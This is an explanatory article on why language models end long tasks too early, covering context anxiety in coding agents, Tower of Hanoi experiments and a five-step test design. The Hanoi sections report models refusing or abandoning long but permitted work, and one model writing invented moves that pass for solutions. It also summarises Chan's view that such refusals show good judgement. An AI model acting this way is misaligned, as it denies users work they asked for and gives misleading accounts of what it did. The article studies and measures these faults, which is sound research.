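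Cognition also found a less obvious workaround, using a test version of the model that Anthropic offered with a one-million-token window. It enabled the larger window but capped Devin's use at 200,000 tokens, and the model then behaved normally. Devin had no extra room in practice, so the model's estimate of its remaining space must have mattered more than the actual limit. Cognition published no figures for this comparison, but it is unusually direct evidence about the cause of an early stop. *Lost in Context* (2026) later measured context anxiety under controlled conditions.

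Anthropic deliberately made Sonnet 4.5 aware of its context window. According to the release notes, the model receives an update on its token usage after each tool call, and this helps prevent it from abandoning tasks too early. Cognition observed the opposite, but it doesn't say whether Devin passed these updates on to the model, so the two reports may describe different conditions.

Anthropic's engineers ran into the problem too, and their post on building applications with agents describes two ways of dealing with a context window that is filling up. Compaction replaces the earlier part of a conversation with a summary, and the same agent carries on. A context reset clears the window and starts a new agent with notes on the work so far and the next steps. With Sonnet 4.5, compaction alone didn't stop the agent from wrapping up too early. Resets did, but they made the system slower and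 more complicated, and used extra tokens.

When the engineers moved to Claude Opus 4.5, they dropped the resets because the new model had "largely removed" the behaviour. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes further, saying the behaviour was gone and the resets no longer served a purpose. Neither account says how often either model stopped early or explains what changed in training. Still, they show that a workaround for early stopping can remain in place after the fault is gone, and that developers should test for the fault again with each new model.

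Later models may economise in another way. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) gave models a tool for compacting their own context and recorded how full the context was when they first used it. When the prompt told them to consider compacting only at 85% of the budget, most waited until close to that point. Without this instruction, some compacted far sooner:

| Model | Context budget | First compaction with the instruction | First compaction without it |
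|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi | 128,000 tokens | about 84% full | 29% full |
| DeepSeek | 256,000 tokens | 83% full | 40% full |
| Claude Opus | 128,000 tokens | almost never compacted | 16% full |

These are medians, and the GPT model in the study was less sensitive to the instruction. The paper also calls early compaction context anxiety, but an agent that compacts early hasn't necessarily stopped early. It may finish the job with less of its history to consult. With a budget of 32,000 tokens, Kimi K3 processed 41% fewer input tokens in total when it managed its own context. According to the paper, keeping less context can also have drawbacks.

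### Looking for the cause

None of these accounts traces an assistant's early stopping to a particular length penalty. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* comes closest. It notes that many models are trained to keep their context short, but that concerns how much history a model keeps, not how much it writes. Moonshot AI published the length penalty it used for *Kimi k1.5*, but the early compaction in Kimi K3, a later model, doesn't show whether Moonshot trained it with anything similar.

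Two of the studies offer untested explanations based on training. Ma and Liu suggest that human raters may have marked down long-winded answers, or that developers penalised length to correct an earlier tendency to ramble. Zhang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained its models to decline very long requests, or that the refusals are a by-product of safety training. They also found refusals in a base model, which had been trained on ordinary text but not yet as an assistant, so at least some of the behaviour can arise before any reward training.

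The examples used in fine-tuning are another possible cause. Before reward training, a model usually learns from sample answers, and if nearly all of these are short, it gets little practice writing thousands of words. Zhang and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4-9B that other researchers had adapted for long writing. When asked for exactly 8,192 words, these versions scored 22 and 32 points higher than the ordinary ones on a scale of 0 to 100. Further training can therefore make a model write longer answers, which makes short examples a plausible cause of the original limit but doesn't prove that they caused it.

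Sometimes the cause is the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's messages. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, to make the models less wordy. InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, reports that the instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words. Anthropic had seen no harm in weeks of internal tests. It then ran broader tests to measure the effect of individual parts of the prompt, and found a 3% drop in quality for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April, and says that it hurt coding quality in combination with other changes to the prompt.

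The models' code got worse under an instruction that limited only what they wrote around it. Removing an instruction doesn't change a model's weights, so a length penalty in training can't account for the drop. The tests measured quality, not whether the models left work unfinished, so the drop is similar to early stopping but isn't an example of it.

The episode also shows how hard it can be to find the cause from outside. Around the same time, Anthropic had changed Claude Code's default reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. A separate bug kept deleting the models' earlier reasoning. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline, which Anthropic's tests at first failed to reproduce. A user who saw Claude Code work less carefully that month could easily have blamed the model's training.

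Zhang and colleagues ran reasoning models at medium effort wherever they could choose the setting, so o3-mini's refusal rate may not hold at other effort levels. *NL2Repo-Bench* tested GPT-5 in only one agent program, OpenHands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored almost the same in three different programs, which suggests that the model usually matters more than the software around it. But a line in the prompt might still change a model's tendency to ask permission.

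Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, can also cause models to stop too soon, even without an explicit length penalty. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on sample answers and then with Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They measured premature self-termination, the share of responses that end before the final sentence is complete.

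The share of broken-off answers tended to rise when further training made a model worse. As the amount of synthetic training data increased, the share for Olmo-3-7B rose from 5.5% to 17.5% on requests for help, while the proportion of its answers that a judge model preferred to a reference answer fell from 87.6% to 79.4%. On summaries, the share for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.6% to 8.1% as its quality declined. The training formula contained no length term, so a rise in broken-off answers isn't enough to show that a model was trained with a length penalty.

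The result comes from small models that the researchers trained themselves, and it concerns unfinished sentences, which are a different fault from a list that ends neatly at item 12. The measure can also be misleading, because human-written summaries in one of the training sets often lacked a final full stop. Still, the result means that an answer that breaks off mid-sentence hasn't necessarily hit the output cap, so the stop code is worth checking even then.

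## The Tower of Hanoi experiments: failing or stopping

Learned avoidance is easier to distinguish from difficulty or an execution error when a task has a known required length and the model already knows a method for solving it. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle comes close to meeting both conditions. It has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first peg, arranged from largest at the bottom to smallest at the top. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on top of a smaller one.

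To move $n$ disks, the player moves the top $n - 1$ to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its target, and then moves the other $n - 1$ on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1$$

Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer, but each move stays simple. The number of tokens per move depends on the format and how the model splits text into tokens. Published estimates range from 10 to 25.

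| Disks | Moves | Tokens at 10 per move | Tokens at 25 per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 775 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 6,375 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 25,575 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 102,375 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 819,175 |

### Apple's experiment

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested language models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. The Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The team analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size, using a simulator to check the moves. An answer was marked wrong if it contained even one illegal move or ended before reaching the goal.

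The reasoning models did well on small stacks, but their accuracy began to drop at seven or eight disks and then fell to almost zero. DeepSeek-R1 still succeeded in 18% of its attempts at eight disks, but its accuracy collapsed at nine. The amount of reasoning grew with the number of disks, then shrank near the point where accuracy collapsed, even though the models were mostly far below the cap. This decline in reasoning was sharpest in o3-mini and milder in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues interpret it as a fundamental limit on how these models scale their reasoning.

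Two other results give more evidence about the cause. The models did no better when the prompt included the full algorithm, so the difficulty was probably not in finding the method. The first wrong move also came early, around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and move 100 of 1,023 with ten. Truncation can't explain an illegal move a few hundred tokens into the list.

The team kept only answers in the requested format, which included a list of moves. An outright refusal has no such list, so this filter may have removed the clearest cases of stopping early from the results.

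### "I'll stop here"

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the models knew how to continue and chose not to. His main evidence is an output that someone who repeated the experiment posted on Twitter: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

The first version of Lawsen's comment claimed that the answers ran into the output cap. It assumed that models rewrite the growing list of moves at every step, but readers pointed out that they don't. The corrected version counts only the final list, at 10 tokens per move. By that count, a 12-disk solution fits within 64,000 tokens, but most models collapsed before nine disks, where the list takes about 5,000. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found no truncation in its Hanoi tests with a budget of 30,000 tokens. In the revision,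 Lawsen argues that models stop early because they misjudge how many tokens they have available.

He then asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, rather than for the moves themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens.

Lawsen acknowledges that he ran too few trials for firm statistics. A correct program also shows only that the model knows the method, not that it could write 1,023 correct moves in a row. In an appendix answering their critics, Shojaee and colleagues note that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model may be able to reproduce one from memory. The quoted output shows that a model sometimes stops on purpose, but not how often it does so.

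Claude Opus wrote most of the comment, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Lawsen later called it a joke filled with errors. Kellogg (2025), a blogger, quotes him as saying he meant it as obvious satire and realised he had "messed up" when people took it seriously. The comment did correctly point out that some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, had no solution, and Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those puzzle sizes from their analysis.

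Chan (2025), in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, repeated the Hanoi test and found better evidence for deliberate stopping. From nine disks up, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then listed wrong moves without working them out. Claude Opus 4 regularly refused to try. This behaviour could explain both the shrinking reasoning and the early wrong moves in Apple's results. Chan regards it as good judgement, since a sensible person would also write a program instead of a thousand moves. That defence works better for the refusals than for the invented lists, which a user could mistake for real solutions. He gives no counts, so his account doesn't show how many failures had this cause.

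Chan also suggests in a footnote that training might produce the behaviour, because reward training mostly consists of maths and coding problems where carrying out an algorithm by hand for hundreds of steps is seldom a good approach. This is a guess, but a useful one, because a model could learn to avoid long lists in this way without any length penalty.

### Asking for a few moves at a time

If a model stops because the full answer is long, asking for fewer moves at a time should help. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They gave the model the current position, asked for a fixed number of further moves, and sent a new request from the resulting position. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, and the researchers conclude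 that output limits were only part of the problem.

The test removes the need for a long answer, but all 255 moves still have to be right, so small errors add up as before. Each request also starts in the middle of the solution, and working out the next move from there may be harder than continuing a list.

In a second version, two copies of the model took turns and shared a memory of the moves. They struggled with four or more disks. They usually made only legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. Four disks need only 15 moves, so a length cap or a reluctance to write long lists is unlikely to explain the failures.

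The same model reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves, not many fewer than eight disks require. Gemini can evidently write a list of that length when the moves are easy enough, so it is less likely that it avoids long lists in general.

### How small slips add up

Execution errors could also produce a collapse. As with the shopkeeper's translations, the risk grows with length. If each move is right with probability $q$ and errors are independent, the chance of a flawless answer is

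$$P = q^{\,2^n - 1}$$

| Accuracy per move | 7 disks (127 moves) | 8 disks (255) | 10 disks (1,023) | 12 disks (4,095) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 28% | 8% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 99.9% | 88% | 77% | 36% | 1.7% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 66% |

At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would solve most eight-disk puzzles and almost no 12-disk ones, even if it never stopped early. A grader that accepts only perfect answers would record this as a collapse.

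*BeyondBench* (2025) describes a slip of this kind by Qwen3-4B, a small model, on seven disks. According to the paper, the first 22 moves were correct and the next one was illegal. The model continued with invalid moves until move 63, then declared the puzzle solved. The full solution takes 127 moves, while the solution for six disks takes 63. Counting the moves alone wouldn't distinguish this answer from an early stop.

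Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random sampling caused the failures by setting DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, so that it always chose its most likely next token. Its accuracy collapsed at eight disks instead of nine, which rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause. The test doesn't rule out execution errors, because a model's most likely token can still be wrong.

Their figures for the first wrong move are harder to reconcile with a constant error rate. If the first error typically comes at around move 40, the model gets about one move in 40 wrong. At that rate it would solve a five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, less than half the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five disks almost every time. With 12 disks, Claude sometimes failed before move 50, although it had got through more than 100 moves with ten. Errors therefore seem to be more frequent on larger puzzles, even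 early in the list. Perhaps more disks are harder to track, or perhaps the model works less carefully when it expects a long answer. Chan's account of lists written without any working fits the second explanation.

### Counting complaints about length

*Lost in Context*, from a group at MIT, is the first attempt to measure how often models fail after complaining about length. The researchers gave six models 30 problems at each of nine sizes, from two to 12 disks, and varied the names of the pegs to discourage memorised answers. API errors removed 35 of the 1,620 results, leaving 1,585.

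A judge model then read each model's reasoning and looked for statements that the final answer would be too long or impractical to write out. The study calls a failure anxiety-driven if the model abandons the task with such a claim, and capability-driven if it tries and gets the puzzle wrong. But the judge's instructions cover only the statements, not whether the model then stopped, so a model that made such a statement and still attempted the whole list could have its failure counted as anxiety-driven.

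| Model | Failures classed as anxiety-driven | Accuracy, 8 disks | Accuracy, 10 disks | Accuracy, 12 disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 41% | 8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% | 29% | 5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 34% | 7% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 61% | 22% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 55% | 16% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 22% | 3% | 0% |

The models differ greatly in how often they complain about length when they fail. Most failures of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 came with such a complaint, which agrees with what Chan saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly ever complained and still had the lowest accuracy at eight disks, so a model can fail these puzzles without complaining about length. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose behaviour in a coding agent made the term "context anxiety" known, ranks near the bottom for complaints.

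Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 74%, 41% and 8% at seven, eight and ten disks. These scores are close to what execution errors alone would produce, since a model with a constant 99.7% accuracy per move would score 68%, 46% and 5%. But nearly three quarters of Claude's failures came with a complaint, which the scores alone would not have revealed.

To estimate how much complaining matters, the researchers fitted a regression:

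$$Y = \alpha + \beta C + \mu_{\text{model}} + \gamma_{\text{disks}} + \varepsilon$$

Here $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $C$ indicates whether the judge found a complaint. The fixed effects $\mu$ and $\gamma$ adjust for the average accuracy of each model and each number of disks. The estimate of $\beta$ was −0.153, so answers with a complaint were correct 15.3 percentage points less often. Among correct answers, those with a complaint were about 2,300 tokens (54%) longer.

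The researchers propose that a model overestimates how many tokens the answer needs and therefore gives up, which they call a self-fulfilling prophecy. When a model's output included a complaint, its estimate of the tokens used was on average 24% too high. When there was no complaint, the estimate was 19% too low.

### What the comparison can't show

The complaints were not assigned at random, so tangled reasoning may lead to both a complaint and a wrong answer, even if the complaint does no harm. The fixed effects also adjust for the model and the number of disks separately, which assumes that adding a disk lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount. But between seven and eight disks, DeepSeek-R1 lost 31 points of accuracy and o4-mini lost 22. If the models that complain most also lose accuracy fastest, the regression will overstate the harm of complaining.

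The researchers collected the token estimates too late to show what the model expected before it started. After the model had answered, they showed it its own solution and asked it to count the tokens, which measures how well it counts existing text. Stopping early could even cause the high estimates, rather than result from them, if a model that abandons a solution then gives a figure closer to the length of the full one.

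Failed answers with a complaint also used more tokens on average than those without one. This is some evidence against the idea that models quit before making a genuine attempt, but complaints were more common on larger puzzles, where even a failed attempt may run longer.

The judging was not very reliable either. The researchers compared a panel of six judge models with three people on 50 samples of reasoning. The panel's agreement with the people had a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The people agreed with each other only slightly better, at 0.48, so the category is vague. The panel found complaints in 21% of the samples that people considered free of them and missed 20% of the samples that people thought contained one. The main results, however, rely on a single judge, and the study doesn't report how well that judge agreed with people.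 Errors as large as the panel's could easily shift the split between the two kinds of failure, particularly for the models that rarely complained.

A second task, finding the shortest path through a grid, gave a similar gap in accuracy. The researchers estimate that the largest grid needs about 7,000 tokens of output, but they assume the model prints the whole grid after every step. The prompt asks only for lines such as "Move UP", and 24 of those are enough, so the task doesn't really test long answers. The correct answers with a complaint were shorter than the others, which is the opposite of the Hanoi result.

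### When the worry was justified

The 12-disk answer is too long for the Claude models by the figures in *Lost in Context*, although the paper says that all its problems fit comfortably within the models' limits. At the paper's estimate of about 25 tokens per move, the answer needs about 102,000 tokens. Both Claude models were capped at 64,000, so a Claude model that called the answer too long to write was right.

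At the study's figure of 13 tokens per move, the other models need about 53,000 tokens to write out the solution for 12 disks. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking had a cap of 60,000. If that cap also covered reasoning, as it usually does, they had fewer than 7,000 tokens left to work out the solution. Only o4-mini, with a cap of 128,000, had ample room.

The 12-disk problems can't account for all of Claude Sonnet 3.7's complaints. Going by the published accuracies, it failed about 86 of its 270 problems, including all 30 with 12 disks, and it complained in about 63 of the 86. Even if it complained about every 12-disk problem, that leaves about 33 complaints among the 56 other failures, where the answer would have fitted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only about eight failures with a complaint, and the 12-disk problems could account for all of them. The evidence that models give up even when they have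 enough room to answer is therefore much stronger for Claude Sonnet 3.7 than for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

With 30 problems, one correct answer is 3.3%, so an accuracy of 2% or 4% is impossible. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 2% at 12 disks is also strange because a correct answer should not have fitted within its cap. Either the reported accuracies or the description of the test must contain a mistake.

### Training the complaints away

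The study's most informative experiment changed the behaviour instead of only observing it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on correct Hanoi solutions in which the judge had found no complaint. These solutions came from several commercial models and from GPT-OSS-20B itself. Training used only the reasoning, not the lists of moves, so that the model would learn an approach rather than particular answers. The researchers also trained a control version on the same amount of data, drawn from all correct solutions, with or without complaints.

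The researchers trained on even numbers of disks and tested on odd ones to see whether the effect carried over to new sizes. The complaint rate fell from 28% to 12% at five disks and from 63% to 34% at seven. The table converts the published accuracies into problems solved out of 30.

| Task | Before training | Trained on complaint-free solutions | Trained on all correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
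| Hanoi, 3 disks | 29 | 29 | 28 |
| Hanoi, 5 disks | 23 | 25 | 14 |
| Hanoi, 7 disks | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Grid, 5 × 5 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Grid, 7 × 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Grid, 9 × 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The clearest difference is at five disks, where the complaint-free version solved 25 problems and the control solved 14. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so the choice of examples seems to have mattered. But most of the gap arose because the control got worse. The complaint-free version solved only two more problems than the original model at five disks and one more at seven. On the small grid it gained eight, but the control gained six, so most of that improvement came from training on correct solutions of any kind.

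The seven-disk result is the most relevant to early stopping. The full list of moves takes only about 1,700 tokens at 13 tokens per move, yet the original model complained about length 63% of the time. Training nearly halved the complaints, and the model's failed attempts across the test ran to as many as 38,000 tokens, but it still solved only two of the 30 seven-disk problems. If the model had been able to solve these problems but stopped because of their length, accuracy should have risen much more. At this size, GPT-OSS-20B apparently both complained about the length and couldn't do the task, so a complaint is poor evidence that a model could have finished.

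*Lost in Context* doesn't connect the complaints to any training method or compare models trained with and without a length penalty. The fine-tuning shows that further training can reduce the complaints, but that would be true whether a penalty, the sample answers or ordinary text had caused them. The newest models in these experiments date from 2025, and no comparable Hanoi results for 2026 models appear to have been published.

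## Designing a test that separates avoidance from difficulty

In the Tower of Hanoi experiments, length and difficulty rose together, so a fall in accuracy could have several causes. A clearer test changes one thing at a time, and the one described here has five steps. Anyone who can send prompts to a model can do the first three and a simple form of the fourth, but the fifth requires control over training.

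### Step 1: vary difficulty and length separately

The simplest long task is an easy item repeated many times. A tester can ask the model to translate 1, 5, 20 and 40 of the shopkeeper's descriptions in separate requests, keeping the descriptions equally easy. If the model translates almost any single description correctly but returns only 12 of 40, the difficulty of translating doesn't explain the missing ones.

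The opposite case is a hard problem with a one-line answer. AIME problems work well here because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A model that fails on them can't be avoiding a long reply, though it may be avoiding long reasoning. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (*Budget Internalization*, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on maths problems with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. When they raised the limit to 64,000 tokens on the AIME, the trained model used about 5,000 on average, while the original model used about 27,000 and scored 30 percentage points higher. Testers should therefore record reasoning tokens separately from the visible answer, and shouldn't assume that every failure on a short-answer problem is due to difficulty.

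A third kind of task has one solution that can be written in two formats. Suppose the shopkeeper also needs a work rota for 12 staff over 28 days, which has 336 entries. The model can write a sentence for each entry, which takes about 5,000 tokens at 15 tokens per sentence, or fill in a grid with one letter per entry, which takes perhaps 700. The tester sets the difficulty by changing the number of conflicting rules about who can work when. Both formats contain the same rota, so finding it is equally hard in each.

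Asking for a more compact format can easily change the task. For instance, asking for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi doesn't test whether the model can carry out every move. Using a shorter notation, such as "1AC" for "Move disk 1 from Peg A to Peg C", keeps all the moves. But even a format that keeps all the content may be harder to use. In a rota, for example, the model may lose its place more easily in a grid of letters than in labelled sentences. The tester can check this by requesting a tiny rota, with three staff and two days, in both formats. If the model does worse with the grid there too, the format itself adds difficulty, and the tester should allow for that when comparing the large rotas.

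Before the test, the tester should write out a correct answer to each task and count its tokens with the model's own tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, to check that the answer fits within the model's output cap. The longest puzzle in *Lost in Context* didn't fit within the cap of two of the models it tested.

### Step 2: vary the stated limit and the output cap

The tester should change the output cap and the stated limit separately, because changing both together would hide which one matters. For the 6,000-token translation job, four conditions are enough:

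| Output cap | Stated limit | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | none | shows what the model does with ample room |
| 3,000 tokens | none | shows the effect of truncation |
| 32,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | shows whether the model writes less when told it has too little room |
| 32,000 tokens | 12,000 tokens | shows whether it still stops early when told it has enough room |

The third condition is hard to interpret alone because a model that stops at 3,000 tokens after reading that it has 3,000 may simply be following an instruction, which most users would want. The fourth condition controls for this. The complete job fits within the stated limit, so the model doesn't need to stop at 12 descriptions to obey it.

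A stated limit that has no effect doesn't rule out learned avoidance, because many models can't use such information well. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that its 32-billion-parameter model couldn't reliably count tokens, even after training to do so. When the prompt gave a limit in reasoning steps instead, the model varied the number of tokens per step to compensate, so the total hardly changed. Zavidnyi and colleagues likewise report that models without training on stated budgets largely ignored them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, responded to the larger context window that Cognition gave it.

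The tester also has to check that the ample cap leaves enough room for the model to finish its answers. A 64,000-token cap truncated only 7% of the original Qwen model's answers on the AIME, but 45% on LiveCodeBench's programming problems. Comparing two models at a single cap can also mislead, because their ranking can reverse at another cap. When the AIME test allowed only 4,000 tokens, the Qwen model trained with that limit beat the original by 35 points, because the original almost never finished. With 64,000 tokens, the original led by 30 points.

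### Step 3: record how each output ended

For every output, the tester should save the stop code, the number of reasoning and visible tokens, the number of items requested and completed, and any remark about length. The item counts show whether the model finished the work, which the stop code can't.

Counting items takes some care, because a numbered line may contain no work. A rubric by Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, is a useful model. It counts an item as complete only if the answer does what the user asked. Placeholders, copied questions and offers to finish later don't count, but a brief answer does, and so does a genuine attempt with a minor mistake. Refusals and technical interruptions get a separate label. With $N$ items requested and $K$ completed, the score for unfinished work is

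$$\min\left(100,\ 250 \times \frac{N-K}{N}\right)$$

The score reaches its maximum of 100 once 40% of the items are missing. The shopkeeper's list of 12 translations would therefore get the same score as a list of 24, so testers should also keep the raw counts. Kane and colleagues used a language model as the judge, but it sometimes failed to apply the maximum, so they recalculated every score from its counts.

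This rubric doesn't penalize small mistakes, so execution errors need a separate measure: the share of completed items that are correct. A pass mark that requires every item to be correct would confuse these errors with avoidance, because small mistakes add up over a long list even if the model always finishes it. The next section covers how to score answers that hit the output cap.

### Step 4: make the model go on

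In forced continuation, the tester gets the model to continue an answer it has ended. With a commercial assistant, the tester sends a follow-up message such as "Please continue." With an open model, the tester can also delete the end-of-sequence token and let generation resume, or add the start of the next item, such as "13." If the model then translates the other 28 descriptions correctly, it already had the ability to do so when it stopped.

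A nudge like "Please continue" also implies that the answer was incomplete, so a model that had lost count might go on only because the message corrected it. To control for this, the tester can send the same message after finished answers. If the model responds by inventing a forty-first product or rewriting correct translations, it is reacting to the hint. The nudge also gives the model another chance to correct mistakes, so the tester should measure how often it repairs answers that were finished but wrong.

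Most published evidence on continuation concerns hidden reasoning rather than visible lists. Muennighoff and colleagues introduced budget forcing, a method that can shorten or lengthen a model's reasoning. To shorten it, the software inserts the marker that normally ends the reasoning, so the model moves on to its answer. To lengthen it, the software stops the model from producing that marker and adds the word "Wait". In one example, a model counted only two r's in "raspberry", then found the third after the software added "Wait".

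On the 2024 AIME, this raised the model's score from 50% to 57%, which is two more problems out of 30. The gains levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the marker too often could send the model into a loop. The choice of word mattered as well. The table shows what happened when the software blocked the marker twice:

| Added text | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
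| Model stops normally | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Nothing | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Most of these differences are small, and the AIME gain from "Wait" is a single problem. But forcing the model to continue with no added text lowered its score on both of the larger tests, so continuation isn't a neutral measure of what a model can do. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) also reports inconsistent performance and a lot of repetition after "Wait". *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) rotated "Wait" with phrases such as "Alternatively" and "But hold on" to prevent endless repetition. One of its models kept improving through six continuations, then got worse at eight. A tester should therefore try several wordings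 and fix the number of continuations in advance.

A failed continuation doesn't prove that the task was too difficult. Zavidnyi and colleagues removed the end of the reasoning and the final answer from the output of the Qwen model they had trained with a 4,000-token limit, then added "Wait" to make it continue, up to four times. With room for 64,000 tokens, its AIME score didn't change, but its scores rose by 2.7 points on the science questions and 5 points on the programming problems. The original model could solve many more of the AIME problems, so they weren't beyond a model of this size.

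Zavidnyi and colleagues conclude that training compressed the model's reasoning rather than merely teaching it to stop early. They may be right, but the experiment shows only that "Wait" didn't restore long reasoning. Continuing after "Wait" added about 2,600 to 2,700 tokens, while the original model's AIME answers were more than 22,000 tokens longer than the trained model's. The trained model might still have solved the problems if something had got it to reason at the original length.

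Continuing an answer also uses up tokens. When the same test capped the total at 4,000 tokens, forcing the trained model to continue lowered its AIME score by 36 points. The tester should give the continuation its own token allowance, large enough for all the missing work.

### When inserted markers don't work as intended

Forcing a model to answer early can help diagnose truncation. The original Qwen model reached a 4,000-token cap before finishing on 96% of the science questions. When the software ended the reasoning at the cap and prompted the model to answer, accuracy rose by 56 points. Most of the failures were therefore due to the cap, since the model could already answer many of the questions.

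But a model may keep reasoning after the software inserts the end marker. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, call this spurious termination. They studied four reasoning models on maths and science questions, using two methods for deciding when the model has reasoned enough and then inserting the marker. In some outputs, the model kept checking and correcting itself in the part meant for the answer, then produced a second end marker.

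The rate varied widely by model. Averaged over five sets of questions, it was between 1% and 3% for Qwen3-14B and between 23% and 34% for QwQ-32B. It was zero when the models ended their reasoning naturally. In one model's results, it rose with the share of reasoning the software removed, reaching about 40% when that share was over 90%. A condition labelled "little reasoning" may therefore include outputs with quite a lot of it, and some of that condition's accuracy may come from reasoning the test was supposed to prevent.

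Koh and colleagues tried several remedies on a 14-billion-parameter model:

| Change | Outputs with a second marker | Accuracy | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert the marker once | 16.3% | 73.3% | 1,252 tokens |
| Insert it twice | 4.4% | 73.3% | 761 tokens |
| Add a closing phrase before it | 0.1% | 74.6% | 444 tokens |
| Prevent the model from producing a second marker | 0% | 69.4% | 2,189 tokens |

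The last row shows why success shouldn't be judged by the marker alone. Blocking the second marker removed the visible sign of the problem, but the answers became longer and less accurate. A better control is to read a sample of the outputs and count the tokens after the inserted marker. Koh and colleagues also increased later tokens' attention to the marker, which generally made the fault less common. This supports their explanation that the model makes too little use of an inserted marker, though they acknowledge that they can't directly observe whether the model is still reasoning.

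The same caution applies to markers that make a model continue. Where possible, the tester should repeat the test with an ordinary follow-up message. If both methods recover about the same amount of work, an odd reaction to the inserted token is unlikely to explain the result.

### Step 5: compare paired checkpoints

A successful continuation shows only that the model could have finished, not why it stopped. Training with a length penalty, on short sample answers, or on ordinary text could each produce the same early stop and the same recovery when the model is prompted to continue.

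To separate the length penalty from other causes, the developer trains a pair of checkpoints from the same starting point, with the same data and number of steps, and applies the penalty to only one. Both have seen the same ordinary text and sample answers, so these can't explain a difference between them. If the penalised copy stops early more often, and the result holds across several pairs, the penalty is the cause. The earlier steps in the test can't show this because they don't change the training reward.

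If the penalty is a hard cutoff, the unpenalised copy needs a generous output cap during training. The test should also include unfamiliar kinds of task, because Xue and colleagues found that longer output limits during training kept improving results on these after they had stopped helping on familiar tasks.

No published experiment matches this design exactly. Zavidnyi and colleagues come close, but their main comparison is between models trained with a limit and the original models, so any difference could in principle come from the training as a whole and not the limit. They also varied single parts of the training, which gives two comparisons that are more informative.

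In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of the Qwen model with a limit of 8,000 tokens. The first copy received no reward for truncated answers. For the second, the software ended the reasoning at the limit and let the model give an answer, which could still earn a reward. On the AIME with a limit of 64,000 tokens, the first copy scored 56.5% and the second 77.2%, close to the original model's 78.8%. So the treatment of truncated answers made a large difference. But the second copy also failed to improve when the test allowed only 8,000 tokens, so it may have kept its ability mainly because training had changed it so little. Each copy comes from a single training run.

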